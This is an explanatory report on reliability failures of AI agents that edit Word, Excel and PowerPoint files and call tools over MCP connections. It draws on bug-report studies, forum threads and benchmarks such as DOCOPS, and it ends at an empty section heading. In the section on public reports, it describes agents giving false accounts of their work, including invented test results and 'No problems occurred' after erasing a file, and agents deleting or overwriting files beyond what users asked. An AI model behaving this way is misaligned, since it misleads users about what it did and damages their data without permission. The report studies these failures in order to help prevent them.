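# Reliability failures of AI agents in office work: damaged files, faulty tool connections and the labour of checking

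## What an AI agent does to an office file

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools, which are programs that read or change a file, run code or use an online service. In office work, agents edit spreadsheets, documents and slides, and they act through email, calendars and business software. Some of their failures are obvious, such as a file that will not open. Others are harder to notice because the page looks normal. An agent may replace a formula with a plain number or make a hidden sheet visible, or a tool may return half the data without an error message. Someone has to check for errors like these, so delegating a task takes some of that person's time even when nothing is wrong.

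### From the request to the saved file

Suppose a manager gives an agent a workbook and a presentation and writes: "Travel in January was 430, not 340. Correct the January total and update the slide." The model cannot open either file by itself. A second program, the harness, runs the operations the model requests and returns the results. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, counts the model and the harness together as the agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise treats an agent's test score as a score for both working together. A damaged file may therefore be due to the harness rather than the model, and the same model may do better or worse under a different harness.

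Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's words, some standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The model responds either with a message for the user or with a tool call, a structured request to run a program, read or write a file, or use an online service. After a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. For the manager's request the cycle might go like this:

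1. The model requests a listing of the folder, and the harness returns two file names.
2. The model requests a short script that prints the January sheet, and the harness returns the cell contents.
3. A second script changes the figures and saves the workbook.
4. A third opens the presentation, replaces the old total and saves that too.
5. The model requests no more tools and writes: "I corrected the January total and updated the slide."

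Every turn in Codex ends with a message of that last kind, such as Bolin's example, "I added the architecture.md you asked for". The message signals that the work is over and returns control to the user. The model writes this message, and nothing in the basic loop compares it with the saved file unless the model requests another tool call to check.

If the workbook is in a cloud drive, or the travel figure comes from an accounting service, the harness needs a connection to it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common open standard for such connections. Its documentation compares it to a USB-C port and lists Claude, ChatGPT and Visual Studio Code among the products that support it. A small program called a server offers tools through the connection. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification, each tool has a name, a description and a schema of the inputs it accepts.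 The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, the harness sends them, and the server returns some content, usually with a true-or-false field named `isError`. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers only its built-in command tool, so tools from MCP servers have to supply their own guardrails.

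### What is inside the file

A native file is a file in the format its application uses, such as .docx, .xlsx or .pptx, with its formulas, styles and links intact. All three formats are ZIP archives, and the standards that define them run to more than six thousand pages. Microsoft's *Open Packaging Conventions Fundamentals* explains that each archive holds a set of parts, and relationships that link one part to another or to something outside the file. Anyone can see the parts by changing the file's extension to .zip and opening it. The Library of Congress's *XLSX Transitional (Office Open XML)* lists what a workbook contains, including a text file in the markup language XML for each worksheet and further files for styles and calculation order. The words in a cell are often stored outside the worksheet's file, in a shared list elsewhere in the archive, and the cell holds only a pointer to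 an entry in that list.

Excel, Word and PowerPoint read the parts of a file as linked objects and draw the page from them. An agent may edit a Word file through a Python library, through Word's macro language or by operating Word's windows, and these methods differ in how much of the original content they preserve. Much of the trouble arises because quite different objects can look the same on screen.

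In Word, a real list is a property of its paragraphs, and Word supplies the bullets or numbers itself. An agent can get the same look by typing a bullet character, or "1." and "2.", at the start of each line. *WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of Word editing, opens with an example in which the page resembles the reference document, but Word has no list to renumber when someone adds an item. People who use screen readers notice sooner, because their software cannot infer structure from appearance. Anyone who thinks to check can do so in seconds by clicking in the text and seeing whether any list button lights up, as a US government training video, *Use built-in features to create lists*, shows.

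Charts raise the same problem. Microsoft's *Copy from Excel to another Office program* describes several ways to put an Excel chart on a slide. A linked chart updates when the source worksheet changes, an embedded chart stores a workbook inside the presentation, and a picture of the chart does neither and has no editable data. The manager's slide would look the same on the day of the edit in every case.

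A cell with a formula stores both the formula and the result from the last time Excel calculated it. In the example in Microsoft's *Working with Formulas*, one cell contains both `SUM(A1:A5)` and the number 15. The stored result lets Excel display a sheet without calculating everything first. If a program deletes the formula and keeps the number, the cell is still valid.

### A total that stops adding up

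In the manager's workbook, for example, cell B2 holds rent of 1,200, B3 holds supplies of 800 and B4 holds travel of 340. Cell B5 contains `=SUM(B2:B4)` and displays 2,340. The agent changes B4 to 430. Its script then adds the three numbers and writes the total, 2,430, into B5, replacing the formula.

The manager opens the file and sees the right total. Two weeks later the landlord grants a credit, and a colleague changes the rent to 1,150. The total should fall to 2,380 but stays at 2,430, and any annual total that draws on B5 is also wrong. Excel raises no error, because B5 contains a number instead of a formula.

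| What the agent left in B5 | Display after the edit | Display after the rent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, recalculated | 2,430 | 2,380 |
| The number 2,430 | 2,430 | 2,430 (wrong) |
| Formula with its old stored result | possibly 2,340 | 2,380 |

The bottom row shows a different mistake. Apache POI, a project that maintains a library for reading and writing Office files, warns that a program can change the inputs and save the file without recalculating. Excel may then display the old result until someone forces a recalculation, which corrects the error. The overwritten formula is more serious because the cell shows the right number at first but no longer updates when the inputs change. A reviewer who compares only the displayed numbers would therefore reject the file with the temporary fault and accept the one with the lasting fault.

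*Skill Transfer* (2026) reproduces developers' instructions that tell spreadsheet agents to write Excel formulas instead of values computed in Python, and that require a recalculation step. The instructions allow an exception when the user explicitly asks for static values. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of financial modelling, accepts a typed number as an input if the modeller marks it as one, but treats it as an error in a calculation cell because nobody can trace it to the inputs or update it from them. Whether a plain number counts as damage therefore depends on the request and the cell's purpose, which makes automatic checking harder.

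### Four ways for an edit to fail

In the most obvious failure, the manager gets no usable file, because the agent stops without saving one or saves one that the application cannot open. The manager loses time but is unlikely to send the result to anyone.

An agent can also produce a file that opens but contains the wrong change. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), a test built on business workbooks, describes one such run. The task was to change a font colour, but the agent changed the cell's value from -0.3 to 0.3.

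An agent can also make the requested change correctly but do damage elsewhere. For example, the January total may be right, but a hidden sheet of salaries is now visible. This is a failure of preservation, the requirement to leave unchanged everything the request did not cover. In another *SpreadsheetBench 2* run, the agent filled blank cells that existing formulas needed to count as zero, and those formulas broke. That run is not a clean example, because most of the agent's new formulas were also wrong. Overwriting the SUM was a preservation failure too, since the manager asked for a correct total and never asked to lose the formula.

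Finally, an agent can produce a correct file but give a false account of its work. It may report that it recalculated the workbook and checked every sheet when the record of tool calls contains no such steps. Anthropic separates the transcript of a run from its outcome for a related reason. An agent may write "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. If there is no reservation, the job itself has failed. When the file is correct, the harm from a false report comes later, because people decide how closely to check partly based on what the agent tells them.

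### Loud and quiet failures

A loud failure produces an error message, or a missing or unopenable file. A quiet failure produces a normal-looking result and no error message. The terms come from *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), an experiment on faulty tools in which the loud faults were timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters, and the quiet fault was a plausible wrong value. The distinction applies equally well to files, though how quiet a failure is depends on how someone inspects the file. A manager reading the sheet would not see that the total is frozen, but anyone who clicks on B5 would.

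More capable agents may make errors that are harder to notice. Of the 83 cases that Anthropic's Opus 5 model failed in Park and colleagues' test, none involved a file that Word could not open, and 59 were valid documents containing errors. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which performed worse on the same test, returned no document in 41.7% of cases. This comparison is only suggestive because it covers two systems run under different harnesses, and some of the errors in the 59 documents would be visible on the page.

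The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets tools report errors they detect. When a travel service receives a departure date in the past, for example, the server can return `isError: true` with an explanation, and the model can try again with a better date. In the protocol's TypeScript library, according to MCP's *Errors* documentation, the host program handles malformed requests and the model never sees them, although the specification permits a harness to pass them on. Some errors go unnoticed by the tool itself. A value of `false` in the error field means that the tool reported no failure, but the content may still be incomplete or wrong.

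In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) queried a commercial search service for records filtered by seniority and number of employees. With the seniority written as `vp` and the company size as `51,200`, the service returned 28,417 results. With `vice_president` in place of `vp`, it returned none. With the company size written as `51-200`, it returned 160,884, the same number as when they left company size out, so the service had evidently ignored the filter. All four responses carried the code for success and no error field. An agent that receives zero results cannot tell from the response whether no such people exist or whether the service failed to recognise a filter value. Ye and Dang blame the service, which seems right in this case, because the agent could have avoided the error only by knowing the vendor's spelling rules or by doubting a well-formed answer.

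Other researchers call such events silent failures and define them a little differently. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) defines them as responses that look successful but do not answer the agent's request. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, sets three conditions: the call appears to succeed, the information is insufficient for the task, and nobody adequately discloses the limitation to the agent or the user. The disclosure condition is a useful addition because it excludes incomplete answers that are identified as incomplete, such as when a tool returns the first hundred invoices and adds that forty more exist.

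Measuring how often these failures happen, and their consequences, takes several kinds of evidence. A user's public report can establish that a failure occurs in real work, but not how common it is. Controlled tests can give a failure rate for particular systems and edits, because the tester knows what the finished file should contain. Simulations of repeated editing show whether small losses build up. Experimenters have to break a tool on purpose to learn what an agent does with bad data and whether it reports the problem afterwards. Comparisons with human workers test whether a whole job meets a professional standard, and prediction studies test whether anyone can tell beforehand which jobs will fall short. Surveys and work records give estimates of the hours people spend supervising agents. Researchers need to watch people check work with known faults to measure the share of errors they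 miss.

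## Public reports of damaged files and faulty connections

The largest collection of public reports comes from programmers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, in which an agent misused its access to someone's files or could have done so. ("YOLO mode" is slang for letting an agent act without asking permission.) Of these, 205 came from GitHub, where many software projects keep their bug reports, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a national database of security flaws. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Codex for 61, and most of the others also concern tools for writing software.

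The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They sorted the remaining 290 reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrations of an attack, and 83 weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm. They labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its output.

Their figures on harm cover the 207 incidents and attacks. In 44% the agent overwrote something, for example by putting placeholder text into a source file or replacing real data with generated data. In 39% it deleted something, and in 17% it leaked a secret such as an access key. The harm reached beyond the project folder in 42%. While installing an MCP server, one agent corrupted the settings file and then deleted it, and the user lost the configurations and access tokens for all their servers.

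In 68% of the reports that record the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as before and gave no sign that anything was wrong. It apologised in 21%. In the other 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results or recovery steps. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

Of the users whose awareness is on record, 83% noticed the harm immediately. This figure is weak evidence about quiet failures, because people can only report damage they have noticed. If an agent replaces a formula with a fixed total and nobody ever clicks on the cell, for example, the error goes unreported. In the 8% of cases where the affected user never found out, the reports came from security researchers.

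Selection also affects the figures on recovery. Of the losses with a recorded outcome, 40% were wholly or partly permanent, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair, for instance with git, which programmers use to keep earlier versions of their files. People who restore a file quickly have little reason to write about it, so the permanent share of all agent damage is probably below 40%. Office workers might recover less than programmers, though, since few of them use git and not every folder has a backup. These percentages are not failure rates, because nobody knows how many sessions ended with every file intact.

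### How the files came to harm

Zhong and colleagues traced 168 of the 290 reports at least partly to the model. Several of the model's mistakes could also happen in an office folder. Agents deleted files that users wanted archived or renamed. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all of the project's code. Another agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home directory, because "~" is shorthand for that directory on that computer.

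Written instructions gave limited protection. In 38 reports, the model did not follow an instruction it had received. In 28, the harness had dropped the instruction when it condensed a long session to save space. A better model would help with the first problem but not the second.

As a remedy, the researchers built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The agent appears to work on the ordinary disk, but its writes, deletions and renames go to a separate store, leaving the real files unchanged. After each command, the agent receives a list of the files created, changed or deleted, and it can undo the command. At the end, the user sees the net changes and accepts or discards them. Discarding changes cannot protect secrets, such as passwords, that an agent has already read, so YoloFS asks the user for permission before letting an agent open sensitive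 files outside the project.

The first test used 11 small projects, each containing a routine command with a hidden destructive effect, such as a code checker that also deleted source files. Working directly on the disk, Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model did the damage in 10 projects. In the other, it inspected the program and asked the user first. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of the 11 projects without being told to look for any. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code each, which made an odd deletion easier to spot than in a folder of several hundred documents.

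The three misses are more relevant to office work. In one, a script copied source files to a new folder and deleted the originals. Claude noted the deletion but treated it as a normal part of the job. In another, an installation script overwrote two settings files with default values. In the third, a program meant to fix settings reset them. Claude saw all these changes and accepted them because they looked like what the user had asked for. The real files were still safe, and a user could have rejected the changes. However, a program stood in for the user in these tests, so they do not show whether a person would have rejected them.

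A list of changed files is also not detailed enough to reveal errors within an office document. If an agent corrects a travel figure in a workbook but overwrites a SUM formula, the list will show only that the workbook changed, as it would after a correct edit. To catch the overwritten formula, the agent or the user would need a list of changed cells.

YoloFS also reduced interruptions. On 112 routine tasks, such as reading, copying or deleting one file, Claude Code interrupted the user an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and its success rate was about the same (99% and 98%). Fewer prompts matter because people who see too many start approving them without reading them. Codex matched the 0.4 average without YoloFS by running commands inside a restricted area and asking the user only when one failed there.

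### Workbooks that break after an agent has touched them

Office users can seldom show the command that damaged a file, whereas programmers can often include it in a bug report. *Has anyone seen Excel workbooks become corrupt after using M365 Copilot* (kdaugherty1121, 2026), a June 2026 post on Microsoft's user forum, describes a typical case. Someone opened an existing sales workbook and had Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Excel, summarise the data. The summary arrived normally, but Excel later reported the original workbook as corrupt and would not open it. This had happened twice, with some files and not with others. The poster asks whether the cause is a known fault in Copilot, something in these particular workbooks, or the way the company stores and synchronises its files, but has received no replies.

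The evidence that Copilot destroyed a file it only had to read is the order of events, which may mean little given a thread from a few weeks earlier. On 24 April 2026, Beebatron (2026) reported in *Spreadsheet Corrupts Upon Saving* that a workbook in use for years had started to break whenever Excel saved it. When the file was reopened, Excel offered to repair it and then removed all its drawn shapes. A backup from five days before and template versions from 2020 and 2024 all opened without trouble until the next save, which made old damage in the file an unlikely explanation. Nobody in the thread blames AI for the corruption, and most of the users suspect an update to Excel.

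Users had trouble finding the trigger even though anyone could reproduce the fault. One reply blamed shapes with bevelled edges. On 5 May another user in *Spreadsheet Corrupts Upon Saving* tested the possibilities one at a time. Ordinary shapes saved correctly with or without a shadow. Pictures made with Excel's Camera function, which captures a region of a sheet, broke the file only when they had a shadow. The repair deleted the two ordinary shapes and kept the two Camera pictures, so anyone who judged by what was missing would have suspected the wrong objects. Beebatron then deleted the Camera pictures from a backup and could save it again, but had not found a shadow on any of them.

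If one of these users had asked Copilot for a summary that week, Copilot would have appeared to be the cause. That appearance might also be misleading in the June cases, since an Excel fault that occurs on saving could produce the same sequence of events. The symptoms differ somewhat, however, because Excel could still open Beebatron's file after removing the shapes. Settling the question would require a copy of the workbook from before the summary. Someone could save one copy without using Copilot and another after using it, then compare the parts inside the two archives.

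Other kinds of damage also occur without an agent. In *Version 2509 of Microsoft Excel cannot open a workbook*, Balangan1970 (2025) reported in October 2025 that a new version of Excel deleted a pivot table from a template that had worked for years, and traced the problem to a simple subtotal. The February 2026 post *excel documents keep breaking* (2026) describes workbooks in Excel on a Mac in which plain values replace some formulas. The user suspected the software licence and bought a new one, but this did not fix the problem.

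This is the same damage that the agent did to the manager's total. The finished file alone does not show who replaced the formula, but the record of tool calls would, if the harness kept it and the user could read it. Anyone who found this damage in a workbook that an agent had edited would naturally blame the agent, and would often be right.

### Damage from the library

The cause of some damage is much clearer. Many agents edit workbooks with openpyxl, a Python library for Excel files. The *Xlsx Skill*, a set of instructions for Nous Research's Hermes agent, tells the model to use openpyxl to build workbooks, inspect them and edit cells. The library loads a workbook into memory and writes a new file when the program saves. Anything it fails to load or write back is lost, even from a sheet the agent had no reason to edit.

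Two threads in openpyxl's bug tracker give strong evidence that opening and saving a workbook can produce a damaged copy. In *List-Data-Validation lost from source file*, Maurer ran a script that opened a workbook and saved it under another name. The new file had lost the cells' drop-down lists, which restrict what people can enter. In *We found a problem with some content in copy.xlsx*, Ryan did the same with a different workbook, and Excel reported errors in the copy. Neither script changed any cells, and both users attached their files so that others could repeat the result.

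Both threads are old, and later versions of the library may have fixed these two faults. Neither case involved an agent, but an agent that uses such a library would cause the same losses. The model might write a correct script, change the right cell and report that it changed nothing else in the workbook, which would be true as far as its script went. The drop-down lists would still be missing, and no warning would appear. In Ryan's case, Excel displayed a warning immediately.

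### When an update breaks the connection

Agents inside office software also stop working for reasons unrelated to the model. In June 2026, ach reported in *Copilot Can't Read or Write in Excel* (2026) that Copilot had suddenly become unable to read or change workbooks on a Mac, although the same account and folder worked on a PC. Another user had the same trouble with every OpenAI and Anthropic model that Copilot offered. Some users reinstalled Office, and one spent two hours with Microsoft support without success. A user with a second, older installation then updated its components one by one. Copilot kept working after the OneDrive and operating system updates but failed after the Office update.

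That is good detective work, and it probably took most of an afternoon, even though the failure was obvious from the start. *You don't have permission to use this add-in* (Salazar, 2026) describes a similarly obvious failure. From about 29 May, Anthropic's add-in for Excel displayed a message telling the owner of a personal account to ask the system administrator for access, but a personal account has no administrator.

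According to Anthropic, some users of the Excel add-in found their chat history and uploaded skills missing after the September and October 2026 updates to Microsoft 365 on Windows. Skills are stored instructions for the agent. If a finance team lost a skill that told the agent to write formulas and never type totals, the add-in would still open and answer requests. The team might not notice the loss until they found a typed total where a formula should be.

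### What developers report about MCP servers

Researchers have done larger studies of bug reports about connections between agents and outside services. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, began with 473 active projects on GitHub and chose the 200 with the most fault reports. They searched these for terms specific to the protocol and read 2,016 discussions from 177 projects. Of these discussions, 833 described a fault in a running server. Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, looked only at servers that use the protocol's Python library. They extracted 3,282 bug reports from 279 projects and studied the 407 that concerned MCP. Most of the others were about ordinary software matters such as screen layouts and databases.

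Both studies draw on public GitHub projects, so they may share some reports, and neither covers the private servers that companies run for their own staff. Owotogbe and colleagues classify faults by which part of the server's job went wrong. Faults in the tools themselves account for 23% of the discussions, data in the wrong form for 18%, and badly managed settings or state for 17%. They deliberately chose the projects with the most fault reports, so these percentages describe their collection, not MCP servers in general. Taraghi and colleagues instead classify faults by where someone would have to make the repair. Their faults divide fairly evenly among the server's tools (32%), its connection with the host program (29%) and its own installation and setup (27%).

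Both groups also surveyed developers. Owotogbe and colleagues invited about 1,200 and received 55 responses. Of these respondents, 73% had encountered faults in running a tool and 67% in passing its result back. The researchers report in their abstract that respondents had met an average of 20 of the 27 fault types. In their detailed results, however, each type had been met by an average of 44% of respondents, which implies about 12 of 27. The questionnaire listed 45 faults, which the researchers later merged into 27. Since 44% of 45 is about 20, they may have combined the old count with the new total in the abstract.

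Taraghi and colleagues' survey received 41 usable responses. Faults in handling a tool's response were the most widely encountered, reported by two thirds of those who answered the question. Yet they make up only 18 of the 419 labels the researchers gave to the bug reports. The two numbers measure different things, because the survey asked only whether a developer had ever encountered the fault. Taraghi and colleagues suggest that such faults are especially visible to developers because the call succeeds and the problem then appears in the output. People may also file fewer bug reports about them, since there is often no error message to include. If so, bug trackers undercount the faults that matter most for quiet failures.

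### One hundred invoices out of 240

Suppose someone in accounts asks an agent how much customers owe. The accounting service holds 240 unpaid invoices worth 96,000 in total, and it returns at most 100 per request. The agent requests the unpaid invoices, and the server returns 100 of them, worth 41,500, with the error field set to `false`. The agent adds them up correctly and writes, "Customers currently owe 41,500."

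The arithmetic is right and every invoice on the list is real. An experienced bookkeeper might question a list of exactly 100 items, but the person who asked sees only the total. Whether the agent should have noticed a problem depends on what else came back with the invoices.

| What reaches the agent | Can it tell from the reply? | Where the repair belongs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 invoices and a note that 140 remain | Yes | The agent |
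| 100 invoices, because the server dropped the note | No | The server |
| 100 invoices, because the service never sent a note | No | The service |

Limits of this kind usually exist for a good reason. Taraghi and colleagues found seven bug reports about responses that were too large or badly divided. Some of these responses exceeded the amount of text the model could take in, and others caused stalls or repeated requests for more. A cap solves that problem. The *Excel MCP stdio server*, a program that lets agents read and edit workbooks, returns at most 5,000 cells per read by default, so a 12-column ledger reaches the limit after 416 rows. An agent can request the remaining rows if the response indicates that there are more, so the useful remedy is to keep the cap and always report what it left out.

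### Other ways for a connection to go wrong

The invoice service could fail in several other ways, and real bug reports exist for each kind.

The agent may be unable to find or reach the tool at all, which is usually easy to notice. Missing programs, expired passwords and mistakes in configuration files cause this kind of failure, and they make up a large share of Taraghi and colleagues' collection. A missing tool can be harder to notice if others still work. One report in Owotogbe and colleagues' study concerned a server for the payment company Stripe that did not offer the tools for disputed payments. An agent could use such a server to list and total invoices but could not see which ones customers were disputing.

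A service may also accept a request and ignore part of it. If an agent requests unpaid invoices and the service ignores the "unpaid" filter, the agent adds up paid invoices too, and its total is too high. Ye and Dang's company search failed in this way when the firm's size was in the wrong format. Owotogbe and colleagues describe a note-keeping server that found the right notes when an address contained hyphens but returned an empty list when the same address was written with underscores.

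Servers sometimes return the right data in the wrong form. One returned a block of program code with each character on a separate line. That error is easy to notice, but a missing field is worse because the rest of the data can look complete. If the invoice server leaves out the currency, an agent may add euros to dollars. If it leaves out the field that distinguishes credit notes from invoices, the agent may count money the company owes its customers as money they owe the company.

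Out-of-date information is harder still to recognise, because it was once correct. In one of Owotogbe and colleagues' cases, the server returned results that did not include a user's changes. An agent with this problem might send a payment reminder to a customer who had already paid. Taraghi and colleagues also found two reports of information leaking from one session into another. If an accountant had several clients, this could put one client's figures into another client's report.

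When an agent changes data, the server may report success although nothing has changed. Taraghi and colleagues assigned five reports to this type of failure, and Owotogbe and colleagues also describe servers that return a success message after the underlying tool has failed. Suppose the agent asks the service to mark invoice 118 as paid, and the service returns a success message without updating the invoice. The agent then tells the user that the job is done, which is false but matches what the server returned. It could find the error by reading the invoice again, which takes one more tool call.

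Time limits can cause the opposite problem, where an operation takes effect even though the agent receives an error. Owotogbe and colleagues cite a browser tool that timed out after 15 seconds while it was still typing text, and another program that kept running after a command to stop. In a hypothetical case, a connection might time out after an agent has sent 60 of 140 payment reminders. The agent would see the error, but if it started again from the beginning, 60 customers would receive the reminder twice, and the agent could still truthfully report that all 140 went out.

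Developers write bug reports to get the server fixed, so they describe the fault but seldom what the agent did afterwards, such as giving a wrong total or sending a duplicate email.

### An audit of scientific tools

*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* reports tests of ToolUniverse, a collection that connects agents to biological databases and other scientific resources. Information can be lost in either of the two layers between a database and the agent: the interface that the database offers to other programs, and the wrapper that turns that interface into a tool the agent can call.

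To find likely faults, the researchers had an agent compare each tool's documentation, website, programming interface and wrapper. They turned each suspected fault into an ordinary request, such as a question about a particular protein, and had a second agent, running a small Google model, answer it without being told to look for missing data. Two of the researchers then checked 198 test cases on 15 tools by hand and confirmed 91 failures.

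The programming interface was at fault in 52 of the 91 cases. It might omit a field visible on the website or offer no way to filter the results. The wrapper caused another 25. In one of these, a genetics database identified which laboratory submissions counted towards its overall classification of a gene variant, but the wrapper discarded that information, so the agent received all the submissions and could not tell which ones counted. An agent would have a similar problem with a list of invoices and credit notes that all looked the same.

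A few failures came from the agent's own misreading. In one case, it described a statistical score as a general measure of confidence, although the documentation defined the score exactly. In most cases, though, the information was already incomplete when it reached the agent, which then stated it with confidence. For example, when a database of microscopy data returned only some of its results because of a cap, the agent presented them as complete. The researchers also observed, but did not measure, that the agent generally told the user about obvious failures, such as a refused login, but often did not mention that a list might be incomplete.

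A stronger model might do better on some of these cases, for example by asking for a second page. It could recover a field that the wrapper had thrown away only by querying the database directly. The same mechanism applies to invoices and proteins, but the 91 failures, 46% of the test cases, cannot be used to estimate a general failure rate, because the researchers chose cases where the documentation already suggested that something was wrong. Estimating how often agents return incomplete answers would require ordinary requests, chosen without knowing where the tools fall short.

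## Controlled tests of edits to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files

An agent can edit an office file by writing a new file to replace it, changing it through a programming library, or operating Word, Excel or PowerPoint. Each method puts different content at risk.

### What each editing route can lose

Rewriting is the riskiest way to edit a file that already contains a lot of work, though the risk is small for a plain letter. When an agent extracts the text of a report, corrects it and saves it as a new document, comments, footnotes, tracked changes and cross-references are lost unless the agent notices them and rebuilds them. Formulas are lost in the same way when an agent reads a workbook as a table of numbers and writes out a new one.

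When a script edits a file through a library, the losses depend on which features the library's programmers have covered. openpyxl's *Tutorial* warns that drawn shapes disappear when a script opens an existing workbook and saves it under the same name. Macros and mixed formatting within a cell, such as one bold word in a sentence, also disappear unless the script is set to keep them. Copying a worksheet within a workbook leaves out its images and charts. In the bug report *Shapes and Text in shape getting lost when saving*, a user lost a lot of text because it was inside shapes. Carpenter (2024), in *Embedded Objects lost on workbook save*, reported that files embedded in a workbook were lost too. An older edition of the documentation, openpyxl's *Simple usage*, also listed images and charts among the losses. The damage therefore depends on which version the harness has installed, which few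 office users would know.

The openpyxl option `data_only` can freeze every formula cell in a workbook, like the total described earlier. The library normally reads a formula as a formula, so a script that reads the manager's cell B5 gets `=SUM(B2:B4)`, not 2,340. An agent that needs the number can set `data_only`, which makes the library read the stored results instead. If the script then changes the travel figure and saves the workbook, it replaces the formulas with the stored numbers. The safe method is to open the file twice, once with `data_only` to read the results and once without it to make the edit.

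The best-known Python library for Word files, python-docx, is better at preserving existing content. According to an early edition of its *Working with Documents*, the library could not yet change headers or footnotes, but it saved any that a document already had. An agent that edits a report and a workbook with equal care could therefore still do more damage to the workbook. A script that preserves the old content can still get the new content wrong, for example by typing bullet characters where Word needs a real list.

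Some agents skip the library, unzip the file, edit the XML and zip it up again. In principle, this changes only what needs changing. *WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how the program that writes the XML can rename the short prefixes on its tags while other parts of the file still use the old names. Word may then reject the file, or open it and discard the edit without warning.

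Operating the application avoids most of these problems, because Word reads and saves its own format, but Excel itself broke Beebatron's workbook on saving. The agent also has to know the application's codes, because a wrong but valid value can go through without an error message. Ding and colleagues found that an agent trying to make a plain scatter chart passed the value 74, which gives a scatter chart with straight lines and markers, instead of -4169. Agents also misread the `LeftIndent` property, which holds the sum of the left indent and the hanging indent.

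### DocOps: single edits and longer jobs

*DOCOPS* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, July 2026) measured how often agents fail at such edits, using 210 tasks on Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files. Fifty tasks require one edit, 40 combine a few edits in one file, 60 involve a longer job within one file, and 60 draw on several files. The researchers based the requests on user posts and published workflows but made the files themselves, so the documents are small and artificial.

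A program opens each finished file and examines its objects. In one Excel task, two totals must be live formulas that use SUMIF or SUMPRODUCT and return 9,125 and 3,385, so a typed number fails even if it is correct. In a PowerPoint task, the program checks for a real table and rejects text boxes arranged to look like one. Other checks test whether the agent changed content it should have left alone.

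To test the checking program, a doctoral student inspected 128 of its decisions and agreed with 122. In the other six, the program had passed three bad files and failed three good ones. In one of the bad files, the agent had put the slides in the right order but changed their dimensions. The program missed the change because preservation checks of this kind can only find damage that someone anticipated, and nobody had written a check for slide dimensions.

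The best combination was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 model in the Codex harness with written procedures, which passed 67.1% of the tasks. Averaged over all the harnesses it ran in, GPT-5.5 passed 72.5% of the single edits but only 23.7% of the cross-document tasks. These averages are lowered by DocTools, a harness with a fixed set of document tools and no way to write scripts, in which GPT-5.5 passed 13.8% of all tasks. DocTools does not account for the gap between single edits and cross-document tasks, however. Even if GPT-5.5 failed every cross-document task in DocTools, its average on those tasks in the other three setups would be only about 32%.

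Excel fell furthest. Across all the systems tested, it had the highest pass rate of the four formats on single edits and the lowest on longer jobs within one file:

| Format | Pass rate on longer jobs in one file |
|---|---|
| PDF | 23.3% |
| Word | 20.3% |
| PowerPoint | 12.9% |
| Excel | 5.8% |

Jiang and colleagues attribute this to coupling, meaning how far one part of a file depends on others. An agent can move a page in a PDF without affecting the text of the next page. In a workbook, moving a row or renaming a sheet may affect formulas several sheets away, and one bad cell can make every total that uses it wrong. The explanation is sensible, but the test did not vary coupling while holding everything else constant. Each format had only 15 of these longer tasks, and the checks differed between formats.

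The researchers sorted the failures into three groups. In "long-term state tracking" failures, the agent makes local edits but loses track of the file as a whole, as when it rearranges a PDF and leaves an outdated page in place. "Destructive editing" damages the file's structure, for example by making a PowerPoint table look updated without correctly changing the underlying table. The largest group is the "semantic verification gap", where the agent produces a plausible file without checking that it works as intended. A typical case is a spreadsheet with believable numbers but missing or wrong formulas.

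These groups overlap, since a missing formula could count as a failure to verify or as destruction, depending on whether the formula was there at the start. The researchers also grouped failures by which checks failed, so the counts describe the finished files better than they explain what went wrong inside the model. Even so, the size of the verification group matters in practice. Agents often read their file back before finishing, but a general look at the contents will not show that a total is a typed number rather than a formula.

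### Do written procedures help?

Developers often try to prevent such errors with stored instructions called skills. Jiang and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without Anthropic's published skills for Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF, and the results were less encouraging than one might expect.

| Model and harness | Without skills | With skills |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 64.8% | 67.1% |
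| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 55.2% | 51.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, Claude Code | 30.0% | 37.1% |
| Gemma4-31B, Claude Code | 23.3% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, Codex | 24.8% | 21.0% |

GPT-5.5 gained five tasks out of 210. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 lost seven, with losses concentrated in tasks that combine a few edits in one file. On those same tasks, the smaller Qwen3.5-27B gained eleven. Differences of five or seven tasks could easily be due to chance, but the gains for Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B in Claude Code are probably too large for that.

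The researchers suggest, based on records of individual runs, that some agents followed the prescribed steps even when a task called for something else. Skills also slowed the work by about 11% in Claude Code and 16% in Codex. A rule such as "write formulas, not values" can still be a good one, but a team cannot assume that a skill will help the particular model it uses, and should test the skill on files where the right answer is known.

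### OfficeEditBench: the requested change and everything else

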